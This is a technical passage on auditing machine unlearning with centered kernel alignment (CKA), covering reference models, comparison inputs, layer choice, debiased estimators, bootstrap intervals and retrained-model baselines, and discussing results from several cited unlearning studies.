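Retraining a reference model in each model's own order would not give separate targets to the models that Yu and colleagues tested. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and they came first, second, third or last while the other three stages kept their order. Removing the refusals therefore leaves the same training sequence in all four cases. Yet the same unlearning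 procedure had very different effects depending on when the model had learned the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but only by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In the largest models, the effect on accuracy in grade-school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

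The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not cover methods that use retain data, such as SCRUB and UNSIR, and it defines equivalence by predictions rather than features. The experiments show that the four models diverge from each other but do not measure how far each is from a retrained model. The theorem shows that local methods can't be relied on to bring that distance to zero, which does not make the distance meaningless.

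For a CKA audit, the retrained model should therefore go through the same training stages in the same order as the original. When only the developer knows that order, as with many language models, outsiders can't build a proper retrained reference. A low score against the retrained model may also reflect the model's training history as much as the unlearning method.

The reference model's starting weights also affect CKA. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, start both the original and the retrained model from the same weights, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. This is realistic, because few people train such models from scratch, but it makes the two models more alike than independently trained models would be. A CKA of 0.95 with such a reference is therefore less impressive than the same score with a reference trained from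 new random weights.

### The comparison inputs

Unlearning is meant to change the representations of forget-set inputs, so a low CKA with the original model on those inputs can mean either that the method removed what it should have or that it wrecked the features. On retain-set inputs, a low score is a warning that the method may have harmed performance on the original task.

Scoring the forget set and the retain set separately misses any shift that all the inputs in a set share, because centering removes it. Suppose that two forget-set images have the features (5, 1) and (5, −1), and two retain-set images have (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). An unlearning method subtracts 10 from the first feature of both forget-set images, which gives them the same features as the retain-set images.

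| Comparison inputs | CKA between the original and unlearned models |
|---|---|
| Forget set only | 1 |
| Retain set only | 1 |
| Both sets together | 0.04 |

The CKA score on each set is perfect even though the model can no longer tell the two classes apart, so auditors should also compute CKA on the two sets together.

None of these scores is a good measure of the features' general quality. Many unlearning methods train on retain data to limit how much the model changes on it, so a high retain-set score partly shows that this training worked. CKA also gives more weight to directions with higher variance, so it can miss changes to a direction that separates flower species, which may hardly vary across pictures of trucks and ships.

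For example, suppose that an encoder has two uncorrelated features and unlearning deletes the second. Across the retain set, their variances are 9 and 0.1. By the formula for deleting one component, CKA is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{0.1^2}{9^2+0.1^2}}\approx0.9999.$$

Across photographs of flowers, the variances are 1 and 4, and the same deletion gives

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{4^2}{1^2+4^2}}\approx0.24.$$

Only inputs from outside the original task can reveal this kind of loss. If the auditor knows the downstream task, images from that task are the best choice. If not, the best choice is a broad collection of unrelated images, although it may miss the direction that a particular task needs. In both cases the score only detects change, which can be harmless. The result also depends on how closely the forgotten classes resemble the downstream task.

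Experiments on models that have not undergone unlearning confirm that the inputs matter. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, so the pairs that were most similar on one dataset tended to be the most similar on another, but far from perfectly. Similarities on medical images and aircraft photographs agreed least with those on the other datasets. Similarities were less consistent across datasets for models trained to classify images, the kind most unlearning studies use, than for models trained without labels.

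Ciernik and colleagues also compared CKA with the difference in accuracy between two models. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with higher CKA tended to have closer accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different features. The exact correlations may not apply to unlearning, because these models were trained separately and an unlearned model is usually much closer to its original. Still, an auditor has no good reason to assume that a score on CIFAR-10 would hold for flowers or medical scans.

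In their work, a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a collection as large as ImageNet.

### Matching the rows

Row $i$ must represent the same input in both feature matrices. CKA multiplies the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model by their similarity in the other, and the product is meaningless if the two values come from different pairs of inputs. In the earlier example of four photographs, swapping the second and third rows in one of two identical copies of the original features lowers the score from 1 to 0.22, even though the model has not changed.

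Corresponding rows must represent the same item, but the inputs can take different forms. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compare a language model's features for captions with a vision model's features for the matching images.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, use CKA without such a match. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a model has memorized its training data. They argue that grokked models are easier to unlearn from because they store the forget set and the retain set more separately. Part of their evidence is the CKA between a single model's features for the forget set and its features for the retain set, which was 0.459 before grokking and 0.129 after.

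The forget and retain sets contain different images, so no forget-set image has a natural partner in the retain set. The sets also differ in size. In the main experiments, the forget set holds 15% to 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes, or 1,500 to 5,000 images, while the retain set holds at least 45,000. The usual form of CKA requires equal numbers of rows, but Liang and Li don't explain how they equalized the sets or paired the images.

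If the pairing was random, it is possible to work out what the score measured. Averaged over all orders of the rows, the inner product of two centered Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ is $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$. Dividing by the sizes of the matrices gives an average CKA of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_X\,d_Y}}{n-1},\qquad d_X=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the first set's components, up to a common factor, and $d_Y$ is the same quantity for the second set. The number $d_X$ is the effective number of directions over which the features spread. It is 1 when a single component holds all the variance, and it equals the number of components when they share the variance equally.

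The formula does not depend on how the two sets relate to each other. For example, with random batches of 128 images, the average score would fall from 0.46 to 0.13 if the effective number of directions within each set fell from 58 to 16. Grokking could therefore have caused the reported drop just by making the features simpler.

The claim about grokking may still be right, since it has other support that doesn't depend on pairing images. In a ResNet, the cosine between the gradients for the forget and retain sets fell from 0.999 to 0.426. A sounder comparison of the features would use the matrices $X^\top X$, which have a row for each feature instead of each image. Both sets pass through the same model, so the features match even though the images don't.

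### The layer

Zhao and colleagues computed CKA in two image transformers, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, on CIFAR-100. They used two unlearning methods. One continues training on the retain set, and the other, NegGrad+, adds gradient ascent on the forget set. At each layer, they compared the original model with the retrained one, and the unlearned model with both.

The early layers stayed almost the same in all three comparisons, while the later blocks and the final normalization layer changed more. The change was concentrated near the end of ViT-Small but came in stages in Swin-Tiny, which merges neighboring image patches as it goes deeper. Retraining and unlearning therefore both mainly altered the later features, though the shared pretrained weights probably explain some of the early layers' stability.

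Unlearning did not necessarily bring the model's features closer to the retrained model's, although it had gone well by the usual output measures. Zhao and colleagues score methods by how closely their accuracy matches the retrained model's on forget, retain and test data, with 1 as a perfect match. The best version of NegGrad+ raised this score from 0.62 to 0.93 in ViT-Small and from 0.67 to 0.98 in Swin-Tiny. Yong and colleagues found the same pattern with SCRUB in ResNet-18 and count it as a failure. Zhao and colleagues instead conclude that successful unlearning can follow a different path through feature space. The two groups disagree about the goal of unlearning. Zhao and colleagues' view is reasonable for someone who needs only the classifier's answers, but anyone who reuses the encoder depends on the features themselves.

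Because the change comes late, an average over layers can hide it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Layer | CKA with the original, model A | CKA with the original, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1 to 10 | 0.925 each | 0.99 each |
| Block 11 | 0.925 | 0.75 |
| Block 12 | 0.925 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The averages are identical, but anyone who builds on the output of block 12 gets features that have changed far more in model B. The problem is worse in deeper networks. For example, if model B had 22 nearly unchanged blocks before the same two, its average would be 0.96.

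The most important CKA score is for the layer that people will reuse, usually the last one before the classification head. A plot of the scores for all layers also helps, particularly if some users take features from the middle of the network. Auditors should also state where in a block they read the features, since Kornblith and colleagues found that this affected how well CKA matched layers between transformers.

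### One vector per text

At each layer, a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), but CKA needs a single vector per input. The two common choices are the last token's vector and the average of all the token vectors, known as mean pooling.

In most language models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a prompt asks about an author whom the model was supposed to forget, the tokens before the author's name can't carry any information about that author, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the change. Using only the last token avoids this, because its representation can draw on the whole prompt. But at the final layer, the model uses that representation to choose the next word, so a model that has only learned to refuse may show a large change there even if it still has the knowledge.

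Wang and colleagues tested both choices to see which features best reflected meaning. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then used debiased CKA to compare its final-layer features with a vision model's features for the images. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than taking one of its last tokens. Averaging over the 128 tokens the model wrote in reply did better than any single token, with a CKA of 0.410, against 0.184 for the averaged prompt.

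That result favors mean pooling over generated text for capturing meaning, but using generated text complicates unlearning audits. The original and unlearned models will often write different replies, especially about the forgotten subject, so the score mixes a change in the text with a change in how the model represents it. In Qwen3, the match with the images depended on which model had written the replies. As more tokens were averaged, the match kept improving with Qwen3's own replies, but with another model's replies it improved and then got worse. The simplest solution is to run identical text through both models, either the prompts alone or the prompts with the original model's replies.

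The choice of token also affects the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues found that features matched the images best in the middle layers for prompt tokens and in the late layers for generated tokens. They also clipped extreme feature values and scaled every vector to length 1 before computing CKA. Scaling each input's vector separately can change the score, so an audit has to process both models' features in the same way and report the processing used.

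## Deciding whether a drop in CKA means anything

Chance affects a CKA score in two ways. An auditor computes the score on a sample of inputs, and another sample would give a different number. Training is also random, so two models that never saw the forget set differ from each other even when neither has lost any capability. A drop in CKA means something only if it is larger than these two effects could produce.

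### Too few inputs inflate the score

Ordinary CKA is inflated in small samples because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's similarity with itself. When a model has many unrelated features, the diagonal entries are large, while the products summed in the other entries mostly cancel. Both Gram matrices are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the cosine between them is close to 1.

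For $n$ inputs and independent random features, $p$ in one model and $q$ in the other, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the approximate score as

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p)(1+n/q)}}.$$

Two unrelated sets of 512 random features, the number in ResNet-18, would get these scores:

| Inputs | Ordinary CKA |
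|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 500 (the training images of one CIFAR-100 class) | 0.51 |
| 5,000 (the training images of one CIFAR-10 class) | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of features, while the debiased version stayed at zero. The formula limits ordinary CKA to about 0.71 in this simulation, because the first matrix has only as many features as inputs, although the paper describes the score as reaching its maximum on random data. With random data, the score approaches 1 only when both matrices have far more features than inputs.

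Features in trained networks are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller than in the table. The formula for randomly paired images in the previous section gives a score of about 0.10 for unrelated features on 100 inputs if each model's features spread over effectively ten directions. The inflation depends on this effective number of directions, which varies between models and between sets of inputs, so ordinary scores from small samples are hard to compare.

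Murphy and colleagues also showed that this bias can mislead on real data. They compared layers of ResNet-18 with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images, then shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA barely fell, while debiased CKA dropped to about zero. An auditor with only a few hundred forget-set images risks the same mistake, since a network could still get a fairly high ordinary CKA score even if its features for those images are ruined.

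### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of $n$ ones. Nguyen and colleagues use this estimate of HSIC, which Song and colleagues derived:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

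The first term multiplies matching entries and adds them up, as in ordinary HSIC. The second uses the sum of all entries in each matrix, and the third uses the row sums. Together these two terms do the centering, so there is no need to center the features first. The formula needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)}}.$$

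For the four photographs, deleting the day-and-night feature gives $204/\sqrt{194.67\times216}$, or 0.995, close to the ordinary CKA score of 0.994. Multiplying that feature by 10 gives −0.334, compared with 0.199 for ordinary CKA. The values 0.995 and −0.334 are useful for checking code.

The second result can be negative because debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. True CKA cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the estimate is below the true value, not that the two models are opposites. This happens easily when the true value is small or the sample is tiny, and four inputs is the smallest possible sample.

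The formula above removes the bias from HSIC, but CKA divides one HSIC estimate by the square root of the product of two others, which brings a little bias back. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Debiasing also does not correct for similarity among the inputs, which can raise the score of any two models.

Another bias appears when an auditor reads only some of a layer's features, for example to save memory. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low. If the sample has $p$ features from one model and $q$ from the other, chosen independently, and the full representations have effective dimensions $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$, the expected score is roughly the true one multiplied by

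$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q}\right)}}.$$

In one of Chun and colleagues' simulations, the two full representations matched perfectly and had 300 dimensions. With 200 features from each, the formula gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1. They therefore dispute that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of features. Debiased CKA gives zero for unrelated random matrices because it corrects for the number of inputs. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for the number of both inputs and features, which matters most to neuroscientists, who can record only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. In an audit of unlearning, the simplest remedy is to use all the features in the layer.

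### How many inputs are enough

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA on ImageNet samples with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images from each of the thousand classes. Linear CKA stabilized at 10 images per class, so they used samples of 10,000 images, though CKA with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30 per class. They then drew 500 different samples of 10,000 images for pairs of six models and found that linear CKA hardly varied across samples.

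Many audits cannot meet that standard on the forget set, because one CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images. A less varied set of images may need a smaller sample, but the auditor has to check that by measuring the error.

Xiong and colleagues analyze a distance closely related to CKA. Its square is $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, with each Gram matrix divided by its number of features. They bound the variance of its estimate in terms of $1/n+1/p+1/q$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of features sampled from the two models. The rate does not get worse as the inputs become more complex, so photographs do not inherently need vastly more samples than simple patterns. But because the three terms are added, going from 10,000 inputs to 100,000 barely improves the bound if an auditor samples only 100 features from each model.

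### Putting an interval on a score

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on the particular inputs in the sample. The usual method draws $n$ inputs from the sample with replacement, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. Drawing with replacement puts copies of the same input in different rows of each kernel matrix. On average, $n-1$ off-diagonal entries compare an input with its own copy, almost as many as the $n$ entries on the diagonal. The bootstrap therefore restores much of the bias that debiasing removed.

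Resampling whole batches avoids the problem. Nguyen and colleagues compute CKA in batches of 256 inputs to save memory, averaging each of the three $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ values over the batches before dividing. The same calculation gives an interval:

1. Split the inputs at random into batches that do not overlap. With 10,000 inputs, there are 39 full batches of 256.
2. In each batch, compute $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)$, $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)$, using the same inputs for both models.
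3. Draw 39 batches with replacement, average each of the three values over them, and combine the averages into one CKA score.
4. Repeat the third step 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores are the ends of a 95% interval.

A forget set of 500 images needs smaller batches, such as 20 batches of 25. To compare two unlearning methods, the auditor should use the same batches for both and compute the interval for the difference between their scores, because some of the sampling error cancels.

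For their distance, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and features together, which makes sense when the features are themselves a sample. An auditor who reads a whole layer needs to resample only the inputs. Xiong and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. In unlearning, this happens when a method hardly changes the features, so an extremely narrow CKA interval just below 1 is not very reliable.

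A permutation test checks for something else, whether two sets of features are related at all. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one matrix $K$ times and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing}}{K+1}.$$

They also set a threshold near the top of the shuffled scores, count anything below it as zero and rescale the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. This is useful for checking whether a very low score still reflects any similarity. A score above the threshold cannot show that unlearning worked or did no harm, because an unlearned model starts as a copy of the original, and almost any relationship between the two is enough to exceed the threshold.

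Gröger and colleagues also found that searching many pairs of layers and reporting the highest score inflates the result, more so in deeper networks. Searching for the layer with the lowest score biases the result downward. Choosing the layer beforehand avoids both biases. If an auditor must search, they should repeat the search on the baseline models.

### How much retrained models differ from each other

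The bootstrap interval treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. Yong and colleagues measured this variation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the forgotten class. They trained ten models without the airplane images, each with a different random seed, and computed CKA between the models at the last layer before the head.

CKA scores between retrained models ranged from 0.914 to 0.936 on the retain set and from 0.777 to 0.836 on the forget set. A CKA of 0.80 with a retrained model is therefore normal on airplanes, the forget set, but well below the range for the other classes.

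Ten models make 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model belongs to nine of them. Yong and colleagues therefore resampled the models instead of the pairs. In each of 10,000 resamples, they built a new interval from the pairs of retrained models and checked whether the unlearned model fell outside it. They labeled the mismatch "Detected" if the unlearned model fell outside in at least 95% of the resamples, "No signature" if it did so in 5% or less, and "Inconclusive" otherwise. They stress that the test works in only one direction, so falling inside the interval does not certify that a model has forgotten.

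As a control, the same test was run on a retrained model that was not one of the ten. Its CKA fell outside the intervals in only about 0.1% of resamples, on both the forget set and the retain set, so the test does not flag every new model.

The table gives each model's average CKA with the ten retrained models, ordered by the score on the retain set. POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of the method from Le and colleagues. POUR-P only projects the features of the last layer, while POUR-D trains the network further. Boundary Shrink shifts the network's decision boundaries to shrink the region assigned to the forgotten class. The last column shows how well a linear probe recognized airplanes.

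| Model | Retain CKA | Retain accuracy | Forget CKA | Probe on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (control) | 0.926 | 98.74% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| Original | 0.916 | 98.35% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.915 | 98.36% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0.897 | 97.39% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0.891 | 96.90% | 0.630 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.819 | 98.98% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.786 | 97.87% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
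| Boundary Shrink | 0.750 | 84.27% | 0.443 | 49.4% |
| UNSIR | 0.044 | 27.55% | 0.017 | 54.2% |

All seven methods were rated "Detected" on the forget set. On the retain set, six were rated "Detected" and POUR-P was inconclusive, falling outside the interval in 67% of resamples. Yet forget accuracy was zero or almost zero for every method except Boundary Shrink, which still classified 13.6% of the airplanes correctly.

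#### Retain CKA and retain accuracy

The verdict on the retain set was the same for SSD (CKA 0.897) and UNSIR (CKA 0.044). UNSIR had wrecked the network, while SSD lost little more than one point of accuracy compared with retraining. The interval is only 0.022 wide, so a drop can be far too large to be due to chance and still barely reduce accuracy. An audit should therefore report the size of the gap along with the verdict.

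The size of a drop in CKA is a poor guide to accuracy unless the drop is extreme. SCRUB had the highest retain accuracy in the table, slightly above the retrained control, with a CKA of only 0.819. Amnesiac had a CKA of 0.786 and 97.87% accuracy. Boundary Shrink's CKA was only 0.036 lower than Amnesiac's, but its accuracy was 13.6 points lower. All three are far below 0.914, so a retain CKA threshold based on how much retrained models differ would fail them all and could not separate Boundary Shrink from the two more accurate methods.

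Yong and colleagues also trained linear probes on the frozen features. On the retain classes, SCRUB's probe scored 98.1% and Amnesiac's 97.5%, against 98.3% for the retrained model. So even without the old head, the features still contained the information needed to recognize the nine remaining classes, although their geometry had changed. The network was trained on these classes, however, so the result does not show how well the features would serve a new task.

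#### The forget set

The probe and forget CKA rank the methods very differently. POUR-P was among the closest to the retrained models by forget CKA but the furthest from them by the probe, which recognized 83.4% of airplanes for POUR-P and 45.1% for the retrained model. SCRUB was the closest by the probe, but its forget CKA was lower than the original model's. An auditor could therefore reverse the ranking by choosing which measure to report.

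Yong and colleagues' probe on the retrained model scored much lower than the 77% that Gao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Yong and colleagues trained it for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. A probe score, like a CKA score, should be compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

Yong and colleagues also measured the shift in the average features, which CKA ignores because it centers the features. For each set of inputs, they compared the direction of the shift from the original model to the unlearned one with the direction from the original to a retrained one. On airplanes, SCRUB's shift was close to the retrained models', with a cosine of 0.925. On the retain set the cosine was −0.280, so the average features moved partly the opposite way. SCRUB's retain-set shift was also 4.6 times as long as that of the one retrained model used for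 this comparison. Even retrained models agree only loosely on this direction, with cosines between 0.44 and 0.65.

#### Early layers

How much a high CKA score means depends on the layer. Yong and colleagues compared features at four stages of the network. In the first three, the original model, which had not unlearned anything, had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model. The unlearned models scored about the same there, except for those produced by Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which had damaged the earlier layers too. A score of 0.9 in an early layer is therefore no evidence of successful unlearning. Only the last layer clearly separated the methods.

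#### Relearning

To see whether the mismatch had practical effects, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five airplane images and counted the epochs each model needed to recognize at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
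| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The SSD and POUR-D models relearned airplanes faster than the retrained models and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests they had retained information about airplanes. The SCRUB model appeared to relearn airplanes even faster, but its 0% accuracy on the other classes is what a network would get by classifying every image as an airplane.

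CKA on the forget set did not predict the speed of relearning. POUR-D had the highest score of the seven methods and relearned faster than SSD. Amnesiac had almost the lowest score and never recovered, even though a probe on its features could recognize three quarters of the airplanes. The exact epoch counts are uncertain because each method had only three runs, but a large mismatch in CKA does not always mean easy recovery.

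### How far the intervals generalize

The intervals come from one network, dataset and training recipe. The CIFAR-10 networks all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, so retrained models that start from random weights would probably have lower CKA with each other. Yong and colleagues repeated their comparisons on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. They used only one retrained model each time, so they treat those results as qualitative.

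How low a CKA has to be to signal a problem also depends on the architecture. In the very wide or deep networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the dominant component is unique to each training run, so two equally good networks can have a low CKA in the layers it dominates. A threshold set using a small ResNet-18 would wrongly flag them.

The 95% in the decision rule measures how stable the verdict is when the ten models are resampled, and it is not a significance level. A simple test of significance would rank the ten retrained models and the unlearned one by each model's average CKA with the other ten. If the unlearned model were no different from the rest, it would still come last one time in eleven, a false-alarm rate of 9%. Lowering that rate to 5% takes 19 retrained models. The distinction between stability and significance hardly matters on the forget set, where the best method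 scored 0.630, far below the interval's lower end of 0.777. It matters in close cases, such as POUR-P on the retain set.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold for "more than chance" can come from the following procedure.

1. Choose the layer, the inputs and the estimator before looking at any results. Use debiased CKA, with 10,000 varied inputs where possible.
2. Retrain several models without the forget set, changing only the random seed. Keep at least one out of the baseline as a control.
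3. Compute CKA between every pair of the others, separately for each set of inputs, and resample the models to see how stable the range is.
4. Test the control, which should fall inside the range, and the original model. If the original also falls inside, the test cannot detect a complete failure to unlearn on those inputs.
5. Compute the unlearned model's CKA with the same retrained models, along with a bootstrap interval over the inputs. If that interval crosses the edge of the range, the result is undecided.
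6. Report the range, the score and the distance between them.

The retain set in the experiment by Yong and colleagues fails the fourth step because the original model's score is just inside the range. CKA on the retain set can detect collateral damage in that experiment, but can't show that anything was forgotten.

Comparing an unlearned model with the original needs a different baseline, the CKA between the original and retrained models. In the same experiment, this was 0.916 on the retain set and 0.580 on the forget set. An unlearned model whose retain-set CKA with the original is 0.95 has therefore changed less on that set than a retrained model would, while one that scores 0.70 has changed far more.

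Without these baselines, it is easy to choose the wrong target for CKA. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots each unlearned model's CKA with the original against its CKA with a retrained model, and places the ideal toward the corner where similarity to the original is low and similarity to the retrained model is high. But a perfect unlearned model would be as similar to the original as a retrained model is. On the retain set of Yong and colleagues, that similarity is 0.916, far from the corner. Pushing the score below that value would move the model away from the correct result.

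The procedure can show that a drop is larger than chance, but not how large a drop a user can tolerate.

### When retraining costs too much

For small networks, the compute required is a weak reason to skip the retrained baseline. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models in a total of 3,519 seconds, just under an hour, on an A100 graphics processor, and used them as the baseline for all seven methods. Each new forget set needs its own retrained models, so the total compute grows if the forget set keeps changing. For a large language model, even one full retraining may be infeasible.

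If the data to be removed entered the model only during fine-tuning, Yong and colleagues suggest repeating just that stage. The auditor fine-tunes the released base model several times without the forget set. This gives a proper baseline with a fraction of the compute needed to retrain from scratch, but it does not work for data from pretraining.

An auditor with only enough compute to retrain one model can still check whether the unlearned model's features are closer to the retrained model's than the original model's features were. One retrained model doesn't show how much CKA varies between retraining runs, so small differences should not count. Retraining smaller versions of the network gives a rough estimate of that variation, but Nguyen and colleagues' findings about wide and deep networks make it risky to apply the estimate to the full-size model.

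If retraining is not possible, control runs can show how much the features change for reasons unrelated to forgetting. One control continues training the original model on the retain set for as many steps as the unlearning took, with several seeds. Another runs the same unlearning method on a random set of examples as large as the forget set. If the real unlearning lowers CKA with the original model no more than these controls do, the drop is not specific to the forgotten data. If it lowers CKA much more, some of the drop is specific to that data, but only a retrained model could show whether leaving the data out would have had the same effect.

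## What CKA audits of unlearned image classifiers have found

Two audits of ImageNet classifiers measured both CKA and accuracy on other datasets, which makes it possible to check whether one predicts the other.

### A hundred classes removed from ImageNet

Kim and colleagues (2026) object that most evaluations of unlearning use small datasets and examine only the network's outputs. They used nine methods to remove 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then compared each unlearned model's features with those of the original and retrained models. They also measured 5-nearest-neighbor accuracy on three datasets not used in the unlearning. Office-Home contains everyday objects in photographs, product pictures, clip art and paintings. DomainNet also mixes visual styles but is larger. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species.

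The methods failed in two ways. Gradient ascent, random labeling and SalUn severely damaged the features, leaving very low CKA scores and k-NN accuracy. The other six, which include pseudo-labeling, SCRUB, DUCK, SCAR and contrastive unlearning, kept the features usable, but Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent success of such methods comes from changes in the classification head. All nine unlearned models had features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

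That last result is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it may seem, because unlearning starts from the original model's weights and retraining starts from random ones. It indicates failure only if a correctly unlearned model would end up closer to the retrained one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Yong and colleagues, that was clearly true on forget-set images but barely true on retain-set images.

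Kim and colleagues also combine CKA and k-NN accuracy into a single score for the features, called AGR. A combined score makes methods easier to rank, but it hides cases where a method does well on one measure and poorly on the other. AGR also can't show whether CKA predicts k-NN accuracy, since it contains both.

### Testing CKA against accuracy on birds

The separate scores can help with that. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same methods. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ methods, and $d$ for the difference between a method's two ranks,

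$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the nine methods in Kim and colleagues' table of results, this formula gives a correlation of about 0.74 between CKA, measured against the retrained model, and k-NN accuracy on CUB. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the three methods that collapsed, so it is weaker evidence for CKA than it looks. For the other six, the correlation is about 0.13 (0.12 with a correction for ties).

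Three collapsed methods are enough to produce a high rank correlation on their own. If they come last on both measures, in the same order, and the other six fall in random order, the sum of squared rank differences, $\sum d^2$, averages 35. The correlation over all nine methods then averages $1-6\times35/720$, or about 0.71.

Among the six methods, a higher CKA with the retrained model did not always mean better bird classification. Contrastive unlearning had a CKA of 0.759 and classified 33.9% of the birds correctly, while SCRUB had a lower CKA of 0.638 but classified 42.2% correctly.

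CKA did much better on Office-Home, where the same calculation for the six methods gives about 0.94. On DomainNet it gives about 0.43. One plausible reason is that Office-Home's everyday objects resemble many ImageNet classes, so recognizing them depends on the high-variance directions that dominate CKA, while bird species differ in finer details. But six methods is a very small sample. Two unrelated orderings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.83, positive or negative, about 6% of the time, and only the Office-Home correlation is that strong.

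### A method that drives CKA down

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, treat the similarity between unlearned and original features as a problem to solve. Their method, EC, attaches small extra networks after the first three of the encoder's four stages and applies two losses at every stage. One is the usual classification loss on retain-set images. The other pulls the features of forget-set images toward those of retain-set images. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of a forget-set image and $z_j$ that of a retain-set image, both scaled to length 1, the second loss is

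$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CU}}=-\frac{1}{|D_f||D_r|}\sum_{i,j}\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\tau},$$

where $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets and $\tau$ is a constant. With the retain-set features held fixed, this loss is smallest when every forget-set vector points in the same direction, toward the retain-set average. It therefore works against the differences among forget-set images, which are what CKA compares. The four stages have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so the deepest features count most.

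Lee and colleagues removed 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. They computed CKA between the unlearned and original models on test images from the forgotten classes, and counted a lower score as better. They also used the Information Difference Index (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues, which estimates how much information the later layers hold about the forgotten labels. IDI is 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one.

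| Model | CKA with the original | IDI (absolute value) | Accuracy on retained classes | Office-Home | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 76.5% | 80.3% | 43.0% |
| Retrained | 0.86 | 0 | 77.6% | 78.3% | 40.9% |
| DELETE | 0.97 | 0.73 | 77.2% | 79.2% | 43.9% |
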